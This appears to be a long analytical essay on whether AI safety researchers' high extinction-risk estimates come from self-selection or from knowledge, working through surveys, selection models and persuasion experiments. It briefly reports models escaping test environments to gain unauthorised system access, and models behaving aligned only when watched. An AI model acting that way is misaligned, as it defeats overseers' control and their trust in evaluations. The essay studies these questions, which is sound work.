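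titotal then tells the same story about a school leaver called Emily, who is looking into AI risk. She finds professional researchers, polished videos and a friendly local group on one side, and insults and thin articles on the other. In 2024, titotal put funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars, spread over dozens of organisations and hundreds of full-time staff, and knew of practically no organisation devoted to scepticism about existential risk from AI. titotal's own sceptical articles had earned nothing. The people who do bother to attack the idea usually have some other motive, such as moral anger, political loyalty, personal dislike or amusement, and this affects how they write.

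These observations explain why Emily's search would turn out as it did whatever the truth about AI. They don't show that the less motivated side is right, and titotal doesn't claim they do. The people who warned that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than those who weren't worried, and they were right. The gap in motivation can also close. Climate change denial is false but well funded and popular, because climate policy threatens fossil fuel companies' profits and the issue became part of a larger political fight. titotal expected AI companies to start funding scepticism if regulation seriously threatened them.

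titotal concedes in *Motivation gaps* that the idea can prove too much. It doesn't explain why effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, settled on AI in particular and not on some other threat to humanity. It also only partly explains why fears about AI are common among AI researchers, and this is the more serious limit. Most machine learning researchers have no professional stake in the danger being real, yet about a quarter of them gave estimates of roughly 20% or more.

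One reader of the essay objected that careful work comes from people who care about the truth, whichever side they are on, and that much early work on existential risk brought its authors neither money nor respect. The objection is fair about the quality of the work, since paying an angry critic wouldn't make them careful. But the people who did that early work without money or respect must have been among the most convinced, which fits the motivation gap quite well.

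### The replies

One reply to the Samotsvety forecaster, from a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's communications staff, was that every widespread claim faces some selection. People presumably utter twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but nobody concludes that it is impossible to judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. On this view, selection usually means only that the arguments on the other side take a few more minutes to find. This reply shows that selection is not always a serious problem, which no one had denied, but it leaves open whether selection is serious here.

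A better reply was that people have argued about AI risk for decades, with a lot of effort on both sides. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance matters much less when they are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because few important considerations are left to find. But the same person conceded much of the forecaster's claim by acknowledging that the effort on the sceptical side had been shallower, more like what someone does to win a casual argument or write an opinion piece.

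The point about diminishing returns should still reassure someone who can read and judge the arguments, as long as the subject stays the same. But the forecaster observed that many of the early arguments were about AI systems quite unlike those that deep learning has since produced, and it wasn't clear which of the old concerns carried over. Arguments about the newer systems have had far less time to attract good objections. The point also does little to reassure a legislator who can't assess the arguments and is counting the experts on each side, since the filter affects the count however old the debate is.

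The defender also pointed to a public list, written in 2018, of reasons to be less worried about AI, and argued that someone hiding the case for optimism would be unlikely to publish it. The forecaster answered that the problem need not lie with individuals, since medieval scholars produced many proofs of God's existence without conspiring to suppress the disproofs. The list is decent evidence that its author was honest, but the selection argument doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

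The defender's most useful reply was that the strongest selection may lower machine learning researchers' estimates rather than raise safety researchers' estimates. Machine learning researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers, outsiders treat them as the experts, and they have financial and social reasons to regard their own work as safe. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone also has a strong reason not to build it, so the people who do build it may be unusually unworried about the risk. This reply holds up, so the machine learning researchers' median of 5% can't be treated as a neutral baseline. Members of both groups chose their work partly because of what they believed, and selection could explain the whole gap between the medians without showing which group is closer to the truth.

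The institute's own history also fits the theory poorly. According to the same defender, it was founded to bring about advanced AI as quickly as possible, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided within a few years that the technology was dangerous. He became worried only after he had entered the field. The argument filter can't explain his change of mind either, because it explains who stays to listen to an argument, not how the first people came to make it. But one founder's case is weak evidence about the hundreds of people who joined later, when the field already had a reputation for high estimates.

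Raemon made a different objection in a comment on Noosphere89's post. Raemon had at first distrusted the case for AI risk because it was complicated and a clever person might make it sound convincing even if it was false. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly from reading critics, including the economist Robin Hanson. Raemon thought these critics had engaged with the arguments but missed the main points.

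However, poor criticism is only weak evidence for the risk arguments, because self-selection would produce it too. People who stop after the first argument will write about that one, and readers who have reached the fifth will think these critics missed the point. The views of critics who heard the whole case and still disagreed matter much more. Raemon had come across some of these critics by 2025 and thought that none of their arguments made AI look safe, though a few might change what people should do about it. This counters the claim that informed critics don't exist, but Raemon's judgment of their arguments has the same selection problem, because the case for AI risk had persuaded Raemon.

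Noosphere89 accepts that bad criticism is some evidence, but thinks the selection is so strong and so hard to remove that arguments can provide only limited evidence. Noosphere89 also thinks that in some fields a few people are far more able than everyone else. A small group with an extreme view might then be right even though almost nobody else can follow its reasoning, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a group produced by selection. This is too pessimistic for readers who can check the reasoning themselves, but it fairly describes everyone else's position.

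After allowing for selection, the Samotsvety forecaster still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%, twice the machine learning researchers' median estimate.

### How strong selection into the field would have to be

The argument filter could fill a field with believers, but that doesn't show that selection could produce a gap this large. We can test this by calculating what estimates entrants to the safety field would hold if the field recruited from machine learning researchers, the more worried ones were more likely to enter, and nobody changed their mind afterwards. We can then compare the result with the estimates of safety leaders at the 2026 summit, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

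The 2023 question with a 100-year limit is the closest match for the pool. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 14.4% and the standard deviation was 22.2 points. Grace and colleagues give an interquartile range of 19.9 points.

The simplest rule is a cut-off at the median, so that entrants are a random sample of the upper half of the pool. The median entrant's estimate is then the pool's 75th percentile, which is between about 20% and 25%, judging by the width of the interquartile range. A cut-off alone therefore raises the median most or all of the way to the summit's figure.

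Selecting only the upper half of the pool explains the mean less well. The lower half averages between 0% and 5%, and the whole pool averages 14.4%, so the upper half must average between 24% and 29%. The safety leaders averaged 34%, because more of them gave very high answers than a simple cut-off would produce.

Now suppose that the chance of entering is proportional to the estimate. Someone at 40% is twice as likely to enter as someone at 20%, and someone at zero never enters. If *p* is a person's estimate, the entrants' mean is the pool's average of *p*² divided by its average of *p*. The average of *p*² equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the entrants' mean is

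(22.2² + 14.4²) / 14.4 ≈ 49%.

This is 15 points above the summit's mean. Selection this strong would more than explain the gap, so some entrants would have to become less worried after joining.

A weaker rule lets everyone enter at some basic rate and adds to it as the estimate rises. Let the chance of entering be proportional to 1 + *kp*, where *p* is now a fraction between 0 and 1 and *k* measures the strength of selection. The pool's average of *p* is 0.144 and its average of *p*² is 0.070, so the entrants' mean is

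(0.144 + 0.070*k*) / (1 + 0.144*k*).

Setting this equal to the summit's 34% gives a *k* of about 9.4. Someone certain of catastrophe would then be about ten times as likely to enter the field as someone who put the chance at zero.

The tenfold difference is between the two extremes, and few people are at either. Under the same rule, someone at 25% would be only 2.3 times as likely to enter as someone at 5%. The selection could also build up gradually. If people have to listen to the arguments, apply for a job, stay in it and then be invited to the summit, each step only has to favour the certain over the dismissive by a factor of 1.8, since 1.8 to the fourth power is about 10.5. The argument filter can be much stronger. In the example with receptive and unreceptive listeners, the receptive ones are 243 times as likely to reach the end.

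Selection of roughly the strength that the AI figures require seems to occur in at least one academic field, philosophy of religion. Two of the three surveys of philosophers imply that theists were about nine times as likely as non-theists to choose the subject, and the oldest survey implies a factor of about 20. These figures assume that nobody changed their beliefs after choosing the subject, and that other philosophers represent the pool from which its specialists came. The comparison is loose because these surveys record belief in God as yes or no, whereas risk estimates vary by degree.

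There are also many worried people to recruit. If respondents were typical of everyone the 2023 invitation reached, the quarter who gave roughly 20% or more would represent about 4,600 published machine learning researchers, and the 59 safety leaders would be a tiny sample of people like them. But nearly all of those 4,600 were presumably doing ordinary machine learning research, so a high estimate alone doesn't send most people into the safety field. Other influences, such as moral views or friends who already work there, might be related to people's estimates in ways that the calculation ignores.

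### Where the calculation fits badly

The rule that reproduces the summit's mean does not match the summit's lowest estimates. At least half of the pool gave 5% or less. Even if they all entered only at the basic rate, they would make up 21% of the entrants, or about 12 of the 59 safety leaders, but none of the 59 gave an answer below 5%.

Some of the 12 might have answered exactly 5%, so counting only people below 5% is fairer. On the survey's question about an extremely bad outcome, 42% of machine learning researchers answered below 5%. If 40% did so on the 100-year question, then under the rule at least 10 of the 59 would be such people. The chance of finding none would be about one in 60,000.

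Combining the cut-off with a gentle slope fixes this. Suppose nobody in the lower half of the pool enters, and above that point the chance of entering is proportional to 1 + *kp*. A *k* between 1.3 and 1.8 then gives a mean of 34%, and a person certain of catastrophe needs to be only about two to two and a half times as likely to enter as a person at 5%. This is plausible for a small meeting about existential risk, because people who think the risk is 1% would seldom ask to come and the organisers would seldom invite them. It is less plausible for the whole field, where someone might take a job in AI safety because they find the technical problems interesting, or because they think a 2% chance of extinction is high enough to work on.

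The repaired rule has both a cut-off and a slope to adjust, so it can match almost any group of worried people, and the match is no longer much evidence that selection works in this way. The same lack of low estimates would appear if people entered the field at 1% and raised their estimates as they learned more, or if they stayed at 1% and left for another field.

The required strength of selection is also uncertain because the summit sample is small. With 59 answers, the true mean for such people could reasonably be anywhere from 28% to 40%. Without a cut-off, *k* would have to be about 4.5 if the mean is 28% and more than 20 if it is 40%.

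Other differences between the surveys mostly make the selection explanation more plausible. If causes other than AI account for 5 of the summit's 34 points, the entrants' mean has to reach only 29%, and the required *k* falls from 9.4 to 5.2. If machine learning researchers have become more worried since 2023, the required *k* falls further. Differences in wording between the two questions could raise or lower it.

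The assumption that safety researchers are drawn from the pool of machine learning researchers is harder to defend. Some come from policy, philosophy or the effective altruism movement and were never machine learning researchers. Nobody knows what estimates they would have given before they took an interest in AI. If their starting estimates were lower than those of machine learning researchers, selection would have to be stronger to produce the same final estimates.

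Even a perfect fit would show only that selection could have produced the gap, since estimates that rose after people entered the field could give the same mean. A combination of selection and later increases could also produce it. With a *k* of 3, a person certain of catastrophe would be four times as likely to enter as a person who put the risk at zero, and entrants would arrive with a mean estimate of about 25%. Selection would then account for roughly half of the gap, and the other 9 points would have to come from what entrants learned in the field or picked up from their colleagues.

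## The case that the estimates reflect knowledge

If selection doesn't explain the whole gap, the rest could come from what safety researchers learn on the job. Many of them think that knowledge explains most of the gap, because they study AI risk full time and most machine learning researchers do not.

### Which experts to ask

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) calls many sceptical AI researchers the "wrong experts". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the risk at 99%, according to Field. He argues that most AI researchers specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and that building software does not make a person an expert in its security, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put a building's emergency exits. He adds that many commentators haven't read the main books on AI risk, or know only weak versions of the arguments.

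This argument has some merit. Training in machine learning covers little of what a risk estimate depends on: how systems more capable than people would behave, whether anyone could control them, and how companies and governments would react.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes having been uninformed when he debated the subject. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which he argued mainly from the point that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now sorts arguments into layers. The first layer is the objections that occur to people when they start thinking about a subject, the second is the standard replies, the third is the answers to those replies, and so on. His own objections had been almost entirely first-layer, and he expects they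 would have made people who had studied the subject roll their eyes.

Some scepticism about AI risk therefore comes from not having encountered the replies. But a reply can be wrong, and philosophers of religion also have long-practised answers to beginners' objections. After his reading, Gowers took the risk more seriously but was still too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

In the argument filter, people leave because an argument seems weak, but Gowers also describes staying away partly because he suspected it might be strong. He had put off reading about AI risk because he feared it would oblige him to act, much as he had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

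The main objection to treating safety researchers as experts is that nobody can check their forecasts. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) points out that no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Yampolskiy compares safety researchers to oncologists, whose opinions on cancer people rightly prefer to a lawyer's, though oncologists find out whether their patients live. Engineers likewise learned where to put emergency exits partly from fires. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) is weaker because no such system exists to test.

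Years of study without such feedback can make someone fluent in the arguments without making their probabilities accurate. The machine learning researchers' 5% has the same weakness, so Gold's objection is a reason to trust both groups less and doesn't favour either number. The objection also fits Axios's remark that a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

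The most direct evidence that sceptics know less comes from Field, who e-mailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and then their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The survey used these statements to measure attitudes and did not collect probability estimates.

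One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. A system can't run a factory, or achieve nearly any other goal, if someone switches the system off. Of Field's respondents, 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it, as had 70% of the academics.

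The answers to the statements formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The second group knew the safety concepts better.

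Field reports a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated, where −1 would be a perfect negative linear relationship and 0 would be no linear relationship. Differences in familiarity therefore account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (−0.23 squared). A comparison based on familiarity with scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, looks stronger. Among people who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest.

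Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but the sample is a weak basis for that conclusion. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of it, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. That share would be about ten people out of 111, but the percentages for the four job types fit a total of 86, which would mean eight safety researchers. Their average answers to all nine statements are exact multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered them.

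The seven safety researchers can strongly affect the correlation in a sample this small because they differ so much from everyone else in both familiarity and concern. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale of 0 to 4, and that familiarity had no connection with concern among the other respondents. The difference between the two groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.20 by itself. This calculation uses the averages Field reports and assumes that answers were spread evenly within his familiarity bands. Nearly all of the −0.23 could therefore reflect safety researchers knowing the vocabulary of their field and worrying about its subject. Field does not report the correlation without the safety researchers, which would show whether this is the case.

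The average answers also show what the groups disagree about. On this scale, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI that outdoes the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
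| Existing machine learning methods can produce such AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The last statement comes closest to instrumental convergence, and the groups gave almost the same answer to it. Most academics didn't know the term, but on average they leaned towards accepting the idea, so not knowing the term can't explain much of the difference in concern. The larger disagreements were about whether people could switch such a system off and how soon one might exist. Safety researchers have probably thought more about the first question, but machine learning researchers have a fair claim to expertise on what existing methods can achieve.

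Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. If a gap in knowledge explains the sceptics' lack of concern, a critic can argue by the same reasoning that ignorance of machine learning explains the others' worry. Neither inference is safe unless we know whether the knowledge or the opinion came first.

### Learning and filtering predict the same link

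The larger AI Impacts survey has the same difficulty, since either learning or prior concern could explain why respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave a higher median. Another result complicates both explanations. On the question about five long-run outcomes, those who had thought more gave a median of 15% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% for the others. Both groups gave 5% to an extremely bad one. If people thought about the subject mainly because they were worried, those who had thought more should not be more hopeful than the rest. Enthusiasm probably draws people to the subject too, or else study persuades them that AI will have large effects without making them sure whether those effects will be good or bad.

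The argument filter predicts a link between familiarity and concern even if learning changes nobody's mind, because people who find the early arguments weak stop before they reach a term like instrumental convergence. A survey could test this by splitting the unfamiliar respondents into people who had never encountered the case for AI risk and people who had heard its opening argument and given up on it. If filtering produced the link, the people who gave up should be the least worried, and those who had never encountered the case should fall between them and the people who stayed. If learning produced it, concern should rise steadily with exposure, so people who had heard a little should be at least as worried as those who had heard nothing. Field's question can't separate these groups, because someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence could belong to either.

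Knowing what well-informed respondents believed before they became informed would settle the question, but comparing people who were selected in roughly the same way is a partial substitute. Everyone at the Harvard event had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant correlation between how much people had heard about the subject and the estimates they gave before the talk. This may mean that self-selection explains the usual link between knowledge and higher estimates, but selecting the audience this way can also hide a real effect of knowledge. People who know little about AI risk probably attend because they are worried, while people who know a lot may attend out of professional interest. The uninformed attendees would then be unusually worried for uninformed people, and their estimates could match those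 of the informed attendees even if study normally raises estimates.

### Who chooses to build AI

Machine learning researchers are not a neutral baseline. Yampolskiy stresses their conflict of interest and compares them to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. Selection could also lower their estimates if people who expect catastrophe avoid building AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists career selection among the reasons researchers' estimates might be too low.

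Some people have left AI companies over concerns about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk (Fortune, 2026), and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic became world news in September 2026, told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). Giving up the equity suggests that he meant what he said. But Leike worked on safety, so his departure removed a worried safety researcher from OpenAI without changing the rest of its researchers. A few famous resignations also can't show how many people avoided the field.

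A rough calculation shows how large this selection effect would have to be. In the 2023 survey, about 41% of respondents put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Suppose such people were half as likely as others to go into machine learning. Without that selection, they would have made up 58% of the field, and its median estimate would have been at least 10% instead of 5%. But this would mean that for every worried researcher in the field, another person with the same ability and interests had stayed out. If the respondents were typical of the 18,459 people the survey reached, about 7,600 researchers would be missing, many times the size of the whole safety field.

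Concern about extinction is unlikely to have kept so many people out of AI research by 2023. Half of the respondents had worked in their area of AI for at least five years, so they had started by about 2018, well before ChatGPT made extinction a common topic. Many had still thought little about the subject when they answered the survey, and people can't have chosen a career based on an estimate they had never formed.

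The conflict of interest Yampolskiy describes could still have lowered industry researchers' estimates after they joined. If money were the main influence, researchers in industry should be less worried than academics, who usually have less to lose from regulation. In the 2023 survey, though, the two groups had the same median. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but there were probably only 14 industry respondents. Academics also have careers and reputations at stake, so these comparisons can't rule out a bias that both groups share.

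Many people who worry about AI also stay at the companies building it. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to pace the technology's development, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the large companies, which probably draws people who worry about AI into building it.

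Selection has therefore probably lowered the machine learning researchers' 5% estimate somewhat, though by less than the gap between the groups. It will probably affect later surveys more, because students choosing a research field after September 2026 have almost certainly heard that AI might kill everyone, and this may lead those who believe it to avoid machine learning.

### Whether the estimates respond to evidence

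If safety researchers' estimates reflect knowledge, new evidence should change them. How much depends on what the researcher expected. Suppose she starts at 25%. She thinks there is a 90% chance that AI models will break out of their test environments within a few years if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a breakout should raise her estimate to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) ≈ 33%.

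If the years pass without a breakout, the same rule lowers her estimate to about 8%. A researcher who would have raised her estimate after a breakout has to be willing to lower it when none happens. But if she thought breakouts were equally likely in both cases, she should not change her estimate, and leaving it unchanged would not suggest that she was closed-minded.

Such breakouts happened in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added safeguards.

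These events count in favour of the safety researchers only to the extent that the other group did not expect them. In 2023, 82% of the machine learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought it likely or very likely that by 2043 some leading AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. They were more doubtful that AI systems would take actions to attain power, the only one of eleven traits with a median answer below an even chance. An escape from a test environment in 2026 was early relative to 2043, but it resembled something most of them already expected. It is better evidence about how fast AI is developing than about which group is right on extinction.

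In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field argues that tests which models pass are becoming nearly worthless, because models increasingly recognise when people are watching them and so will seem aligned even when they are not. Someone who believes this should lower their risk estimate slightly after each pass, which will be common, and raise it a lot after a failure, which will be rare. If a dangerous model passes a test 95% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time, a pass lowers a 25% estimate that the model is dangerous only to 24%, while a failure raises it to about 63%. A sceptic might object that good behaviour never counts against such a view, but that is true only of people who ignore passes altogether while raising their estimate after each failure, which would be bad reasoning.

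In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). His estimate depends very little on how present models behave. In the same post he wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to the British radio station Gaydio. He was worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, which he said was happening faster than expected.

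This is consistent, because an estimate like his combines the chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years with the chance that it kills everyone if it does. If the first probability were 40%, the second would have to be above 25% to give a total above 10%. Faster progress could then raise the first to 80% and double the total, even if no model had behaved any worse. There is plenty of evidence about the speed of progress, and AI companies see it early. There is far less evidence about what a superintelligent system would do, so the second probability still depends mostly on argument.

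The same distinction helps explain why machine learning researchers' median risk estimates stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, even though their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. That forecast had moved only one year between 2016 and 2022. The versions of the extinction question asked in both years had no deadline, so AI arriving 13 years sooner would affect the answers mainly by leaving people less time to prepare. The unchanged estimates therefore don't necessarily show that the researchers gave the question little thought.

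The 2022 sample was also too small to detect a modest change. Only 149 people answered the main extinction question that year. Their mean estimate was 15.7%, compared with 16.2% in 2023, but allowing for chance, the true change could have been from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 4. On the question about five outcomes, which many more people answered, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. A year of major progress therefore did not make machine learning researchers more worried across the board.

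There is less evidence on safety researchers. The estimates from the 2026 summit look higher than those of the 19 researchers in the 2021 survey, but the questions differed, and the 2021 group was so small that the results could be consistent with no change.

Even a good series of surveys could mislead, because the field's membership changes. Suppose 100 safety researchers raise their average estimate from 34% to 38% after a run of incidents. The same incidents persuade 100 people outside the field to raise their estimates from 10% to 20% and join it. The field's average falls to 29%, although everyone in it has become more worried. The average could also rise without anyone changing their mind if the less worried members left.

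Following named individuals over time avoids this problem. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Two months later he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows development, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). That figure is a forecast of AI's capabilities rather than a risk estimate, but it gives a reason for his alarm that other people can check as the year passes.

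Christiano was already a safety researcher, so selection into the field can't explain why his view changed afterwards. The OpenAI researcher who wrote the personal statement had spent a career building AI and had expected language models to mature into a limited and harmless technology, as earlier approaches had. Gowers came from outside the field. All three became more worried, but people who become alarmed have more reason to say so publicly than people who calm down, so public statements would show more people becoming worried even if just as many researchers had become less worried.

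A better test is whether the two groups' estimates are converging. If safety researchers saw something early that others had missed, machine learning researchers should move towards them as the evidence becomes public. If the groups differ mainly because of who joined each one, the same news could move both by similar amounts and leave the gap about as wide. Machine learning researchers did not move towards the higher estimates between 2022 and 2023. Their support for a slowdown in the November 2026 survey suggests they may have moved since, but to know whether their 5% estimate has risen, someone would have to ask the same kind of researchers the 2023 extinction question again after the breakouts.

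## What happens when others are made to study the question

Researchers can test the two explanations by presenting the arguments to people who did not seek them out and comparing their risk estimates before and after. Outsiders should move towards the safety researchers' estimates as they learn if those estimates are based on the arguments, but could stay roughly where they were after hearing the whole case if the estimates mostly reflect who enters the field.

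How badly the argument filter misleads outsiders depends on whether most people would accept the case for high AI risk if they studied it in full. An experiment would help answer this if it had people continue studying the case when they would normally have stopped early.

Whether or not listeners are persuaded, the result would not settle the question, because a good speaker can convince an audience of something false, and people with firm opinions can hear a sound argument without changing their minds. How informative the result is depends a lot on who the listeners are, how long they listen and whether anyone checks what they understood.

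### An hour or less

In his survey of AI experts, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, which took less than five minutes to read. Respondents rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. Three of the texts were warnings. One by Stuart Russell explained the alignment problem, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy was mainly about the dangers of technologies other than AI, and one from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, told a vivid story about the near future. The control was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention human-level AI or extinction.

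Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant, and the warnings had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Field suggests that the experts hold robust worldviews and may have been defensive, but the experiment was too small to support that. Of the 111 respondents, 24 left before the second set of ratings, so each text had only about 22 readers. If the change in a person's rating had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the warnings shifted opinion by about 0.55 points more than the WIRED article did. Academics and safety researchers were 1.7 points apart on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to close a quarter of that gap.

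Five minutes is also very little time to change a researcher's mind about their own subject. One respondent complained that the text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

At the event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

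About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered an anonymous poll both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote together, reports that their average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The poll offered seven ranges to choose from. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The changes depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

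| Had heard or read about it | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row describes only two people changing their answers, so it is weak evidence that experts become less worried. The rest of the table looks like learning, since the people who knew least had the most to learn. But if hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently, the well-informed attendees should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, because they had already heard the arguments. The two groups arrived with about the same estimates, and the newcomers went home with higher estimates than the well-informed. Perhaps the newcomers' rise would have faded after a few weeks, or perhaps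 the well-informed attendees had come for different reasons. The poll had no later round that could show which.

The order of the questions is also a problem, because attendees rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments would be more likely to say they had known little, and this alone could produce part of the pattern.

The event had no control group, so the poll can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of spending an evening with a persuasive speaker and a worried audience. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates. They also found that attendees, especially newcomers, became more confident in their answers, and they take this as a sign that beliefs really changed. But an equally polished talk by a sceptic might also have made people more confident.

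Since the audience was self-selected, the poll suggests that an hour of argument can further worry people who were already worried enough to come. The argument filter would predict this effect on the most receptive listeners. The poll does not show how the talk would have affected people who saw the poster but did not attend.

### Four months of paid argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had doubters study the question for much longer. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The others were specialists in nuclear weapons and other dangers, including about 30 experts in AI.

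Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued in teams. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay them for accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more for coming close. It also gave prizes for persuasive reasoning.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster's final estimate was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median AI expert's was 3%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. These figures are not directly comparable to the 25% from the 2026 summit, because the tournament did not count futures in which people survive but lose control, and its AI experts were not all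 safety researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if the participants were carefully weighing evidence. They argue that it makes more sense if people look to confirm what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them in their lifetimes. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

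That last mistake resembles the one De Cruz feared among philosophers of religion. It does not show that the believers' own estimates were wrong, because a person can be right about a danger and still misjudge how many others see it.

A simpler explanation, from some participants, is that very little arguing took place. One commented on the announcement that they lost motivation because forecasts took much longer than expected, and that they had forgotten their own reasoning by the time feedback arrived, often more than a week later. Another doubted that written comments were enough and had wanted to set up calls. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Given these complaints, the tournament is a much weaker test than four months of paid debate would suggest, but they don't explain why the most active participants didn't change their minds either.

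In the tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowing a lot about AI should not make anyone expect more deaths from nuclear weapons. Part of the difference between high and low estimates therefore seems to come from a general outlook on danger, or a general way of putting numbers on unlikely events, that people apply to any subject.

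The gap between specialists and superforecasters fits this too. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI, but the ratio between their estimates was similar for nuclear war. Figures that readers quoted under the announcement put the median estimate of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55% among nuclear experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. The nuclear experts' estimate was about 7.4 times as high, and the AI experts' estimate for AI was about 7.9 times as high. If AI experts' higher estimate came from special insight into their subject, nuclear experts would need almost as much insight into theirs. A simpler explanation is that people who specialise in a possible catastrophe give it a higher probability than outsiders do, whatever it is. The similar ratios are only limited evidence for this, because they cover extinction alone and the announcement describes nuclear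 war as the subject on which the groups were closest.

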